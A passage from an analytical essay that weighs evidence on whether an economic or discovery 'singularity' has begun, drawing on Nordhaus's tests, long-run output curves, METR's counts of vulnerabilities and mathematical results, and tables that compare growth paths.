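| Productivity jumps outside the computer industry | Gains that statisticians miss in computers should appear where firms use them | Failed |

He extended the trends for the two tests that passed. In his simulation, growth reaches 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of all income. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, which would take it to 80 per cent in 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

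These dates are weaker evidence than the failed tests. Nordhaus calls the projection primitive, and it assumes that the share keeps rising in a straight line, whereas growth in his model accelerates sharply. Someone in year 40 of his simulation could have drawn a similar line and been surprised by the acceleration a few decades later.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, last updated on July 1, 2026, uses more recent data to follow 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's. It found "no decisive evidence" of a transformation overall, with strong evidence in two indicators, mild evidence in four and neither in the other six. The two with strong evidence are capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of firms' fixed assets. Output, productivity and output per hour of work are all growing about as fast as they did before.

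The lab dropped Nordhaus's capital-output test because it was unsure which way the ratio would move. Machines might accumulate before they produce much, as Nordhaus expected, which would raise the ratio. But in a real explosion each machine could also produce far more, which would lower it. The lab dropped two other tests because up-to-date figures are hard to get.

An indicator counts as mild evidence if it is higher than in 80 per cent of simulations, so two or three of the twelve should pass by chance if they are independent. Six passed. But the simulations hold each indicator at its 2010 level, so any that have risen since then are likely to pass. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their upward trends. Those trends began long before AI could write software, and they fit a slow shift towards capital at least as well as an approaching explosion.

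The tests make it unlikely that explosive growth of the whole economy had begun by mid-2026. They can't show whether discoveries in one field are coming faster than people can deal with them, because even a large field such as software is a small part of total output.

### Twelve thousand years of world output

A much longer record might show a bend that a few decades of data can't. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He added random shocks to the model so that it would give a range of dates for infinite output, whereas von Foerster's population curve had given a single date for infinity. The median date was 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, and took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than steady growth makes it look.

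Recent decades don't fit a hyperbolic curve well. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s but has lately grown by about 3 per cent, whereas hyperbolic growth should have sped up. Random shocks can explain half a century of slow growth, but they will become a weak explanation if it lasts much longer.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the figures for early periods are largely guesswork. Without them, most of the evidence for acceleration comes from the Industrial Revolution, which could have been a single jump from one steady growth rate to another.

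Estimates of early output rest mostly on guesses about population, and different guesses can imply very different patterns of growth. The series Kremer used has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 5 million in 5000 BC and 170 million in AD 1. On those numbers, the population growth rate was about 16 times as high in the second 5,000 years as in the first. If 10 million people were really alive in 5000 BC, it was only about three times as high. Nobody took a census then, so an error of that size is quite possible.

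If Garfinkel is right, the record looks more like Hanson's growth modes than a smooth hyperbola. Another jump could still come, but we couldn't calculate its date by extrapolating a curve.

### Counting discoveries

The rate definition is about discoveries rather than output or test scores. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) plots every public series of discoveries that its two researchers could find in software security, mathematics and algorithms. They looked for a change of slope around January 2026, whether or not anyone had credited AI with the discoveries. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

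Security showed the sharpest change. The last column of the table scales the 2026 count up to a full year.

| Vulnerabilities disclosed in | 2025 | 2026 | Yearly rate, against 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times |

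AI clearly found many of the flaws in OpenSSL and cURL, but only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 entries mention it. Researchers may not have recorded using AI, or firms may have spent more on looking for flaws because they feared attackers would use AI.

Serious flaws have increased less than minor ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used rose 10 per cent from the previous six months, while the number disclosed rose 45 per cent. Attacks can come months or years after a disclosure, so the 10 per cent figure may catch up.

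These counts are the closest match in the data to the rate definition, because each flaw is new knowledge that somebody has to act on in time. They may also be the start of an S-curve, since an unchanged program has a limited number of flaws and finding them eleven times as fast uses them up sooner.

In mathematics, researchers submitted 743 combinatorics papers to the main online archive in July, about twice the monthly average for 2025. More papers need not mean more discoveries, so METR also used lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. From 2019 to 2025, researchers settled just under two problems a year from Ben Green's list of 100. After Green revised the list in December 2025, researchers and AI systems settled two more problems and half of another by mid-August. Even if the half counts as a whole, the chance of settling at least three in that time at the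 old rate is roughly one in nine, so METR reasonably calls this only a possible acceleration.

METR found the seven Millennium Prize Problems too few to be useful, with one solved since 2000. That judgement has quickly become outdated, given the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results described earlier.

Progress in algorithms showed no clear change in pace. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13 per cent faster in its 2022 release but only 0.6 per cent faster in 2025. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI has contributed five improvements, a small share of the total. METR also listed the best bound on the work needed to multiply large matrices, which had barely moved since 2010, and AI had not contributed to it. One of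 the October proofs described earlier has since lowered that bound.

METR finds the lack of change puzzling, because researchers have reported that AI easily improves algorithms. One possible explanation is that AI companies have good reason to publish security flaws once they are fixed but to hide cheaper ways to train models. Companies may also have spent far more on finding flaws than on improving chess programs. Either way, an acceleration inside the laboratories, like the one at Anthropic, might not show up in public data.

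The note omits most of science because METR could count only discoveries that people can easily score or check. AI is also best at making these discoveries, so an average over all fields would probably show a smaller change.

### What each path predicts

The growth rate doesn't distinguish these paths well, and the other three columns of the next table are more useful. "Backlog" means unchecked results that are relevant to a decision.

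| Path | Growth rate | New knowledge per year | Share of work done by people | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity (rate definition) | Rises if growth is hyperbolic, but can be steady or falling | Above processing capacity | Small and probably shrinking | Grows every year |
| S-curve before its midpoint | Falls, at first too slowly to notice | Rises | Any | Grows if the flow passes capacity |
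| S-curve after its midpoint | Falls towards zero | Falls | Any | Shrinks once the flow is below capacity |
| Linear | Falls steadily | Constant | Any | None, or grows until capacity catches up |
| Population-bounded | Settles at a low, constant rate | Rises slowly | Large | None, or shrinks |
| Regress | Negative | Less than people lose | Any | Grows only if people lose the skill to check |

The first two rows can describe the same years, since a steep S-curve can include a singularity. The share of work done by people distinguishes a singularity from population-bounded growth long before the curves do. But companies rarely publish that share, and hardly anyone counts the backlog outside a few places such as the repository for OpenAI's manuscripts.

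### What three more years could settle

In an invented field, people have counted a running total of 100, 110, 121 and 133 useful results at the ends of years 0 to 3, with each count accurate to within 2 per cent. Growth of 10 per cent a year fits these counts, and so do all the other upward paths in the next table, if they shift slightly within the margin of error. Under regress, the field would start losing 5 per cent of its knowledge each year after year 3.

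| Path | Total in year 6 | Added during year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, infinite in year 12 | 199 | 28 |
| Hyperbolic, infinite in year 107 | 178 | 17 |
| Exponential | 177 | 16 |
| S-curve before its midpoint (ceiling 400) | 171 | 13 |
| Linear | 166 | 11 |
| Population-bounded (β = 3.1, 1% more researchers a year) | 155 | 7 |
| S-curve after its midpoint (ceiling 150) | 145 | 3 |
| Regress | 114 | −6 |

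A count of 170 in year 6 rules out the steep hyperbola and the bottom three rows. The other four paths remain possible, because each can be adjusted by a few per cent and still fit the earlier counts. One goes to infinity, one keeps growing exponentially, one levels off at 400 and one is a straight line. Regress hasn't begun by year 6, but it could still begin in year 7.

The surviving paths differ much more in what they add each year than in their totals. Subtracting the total for year 5 from the total for year 6 doesn't help, because errors of 2 per cent in each could add up to almost 7 results. Counting the new results directly would separate the straight line from the exponential, though an S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 would still look exponential.

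If people in this field can process 15 new results a year, they fell behind in year 6 on the exponential path, while on the straight line they could still process 4 more a year. The totals can't show which has happened, but a count of the results still waiting to be checked could within a year or two, even if nobody yet knew which curve the field was on.
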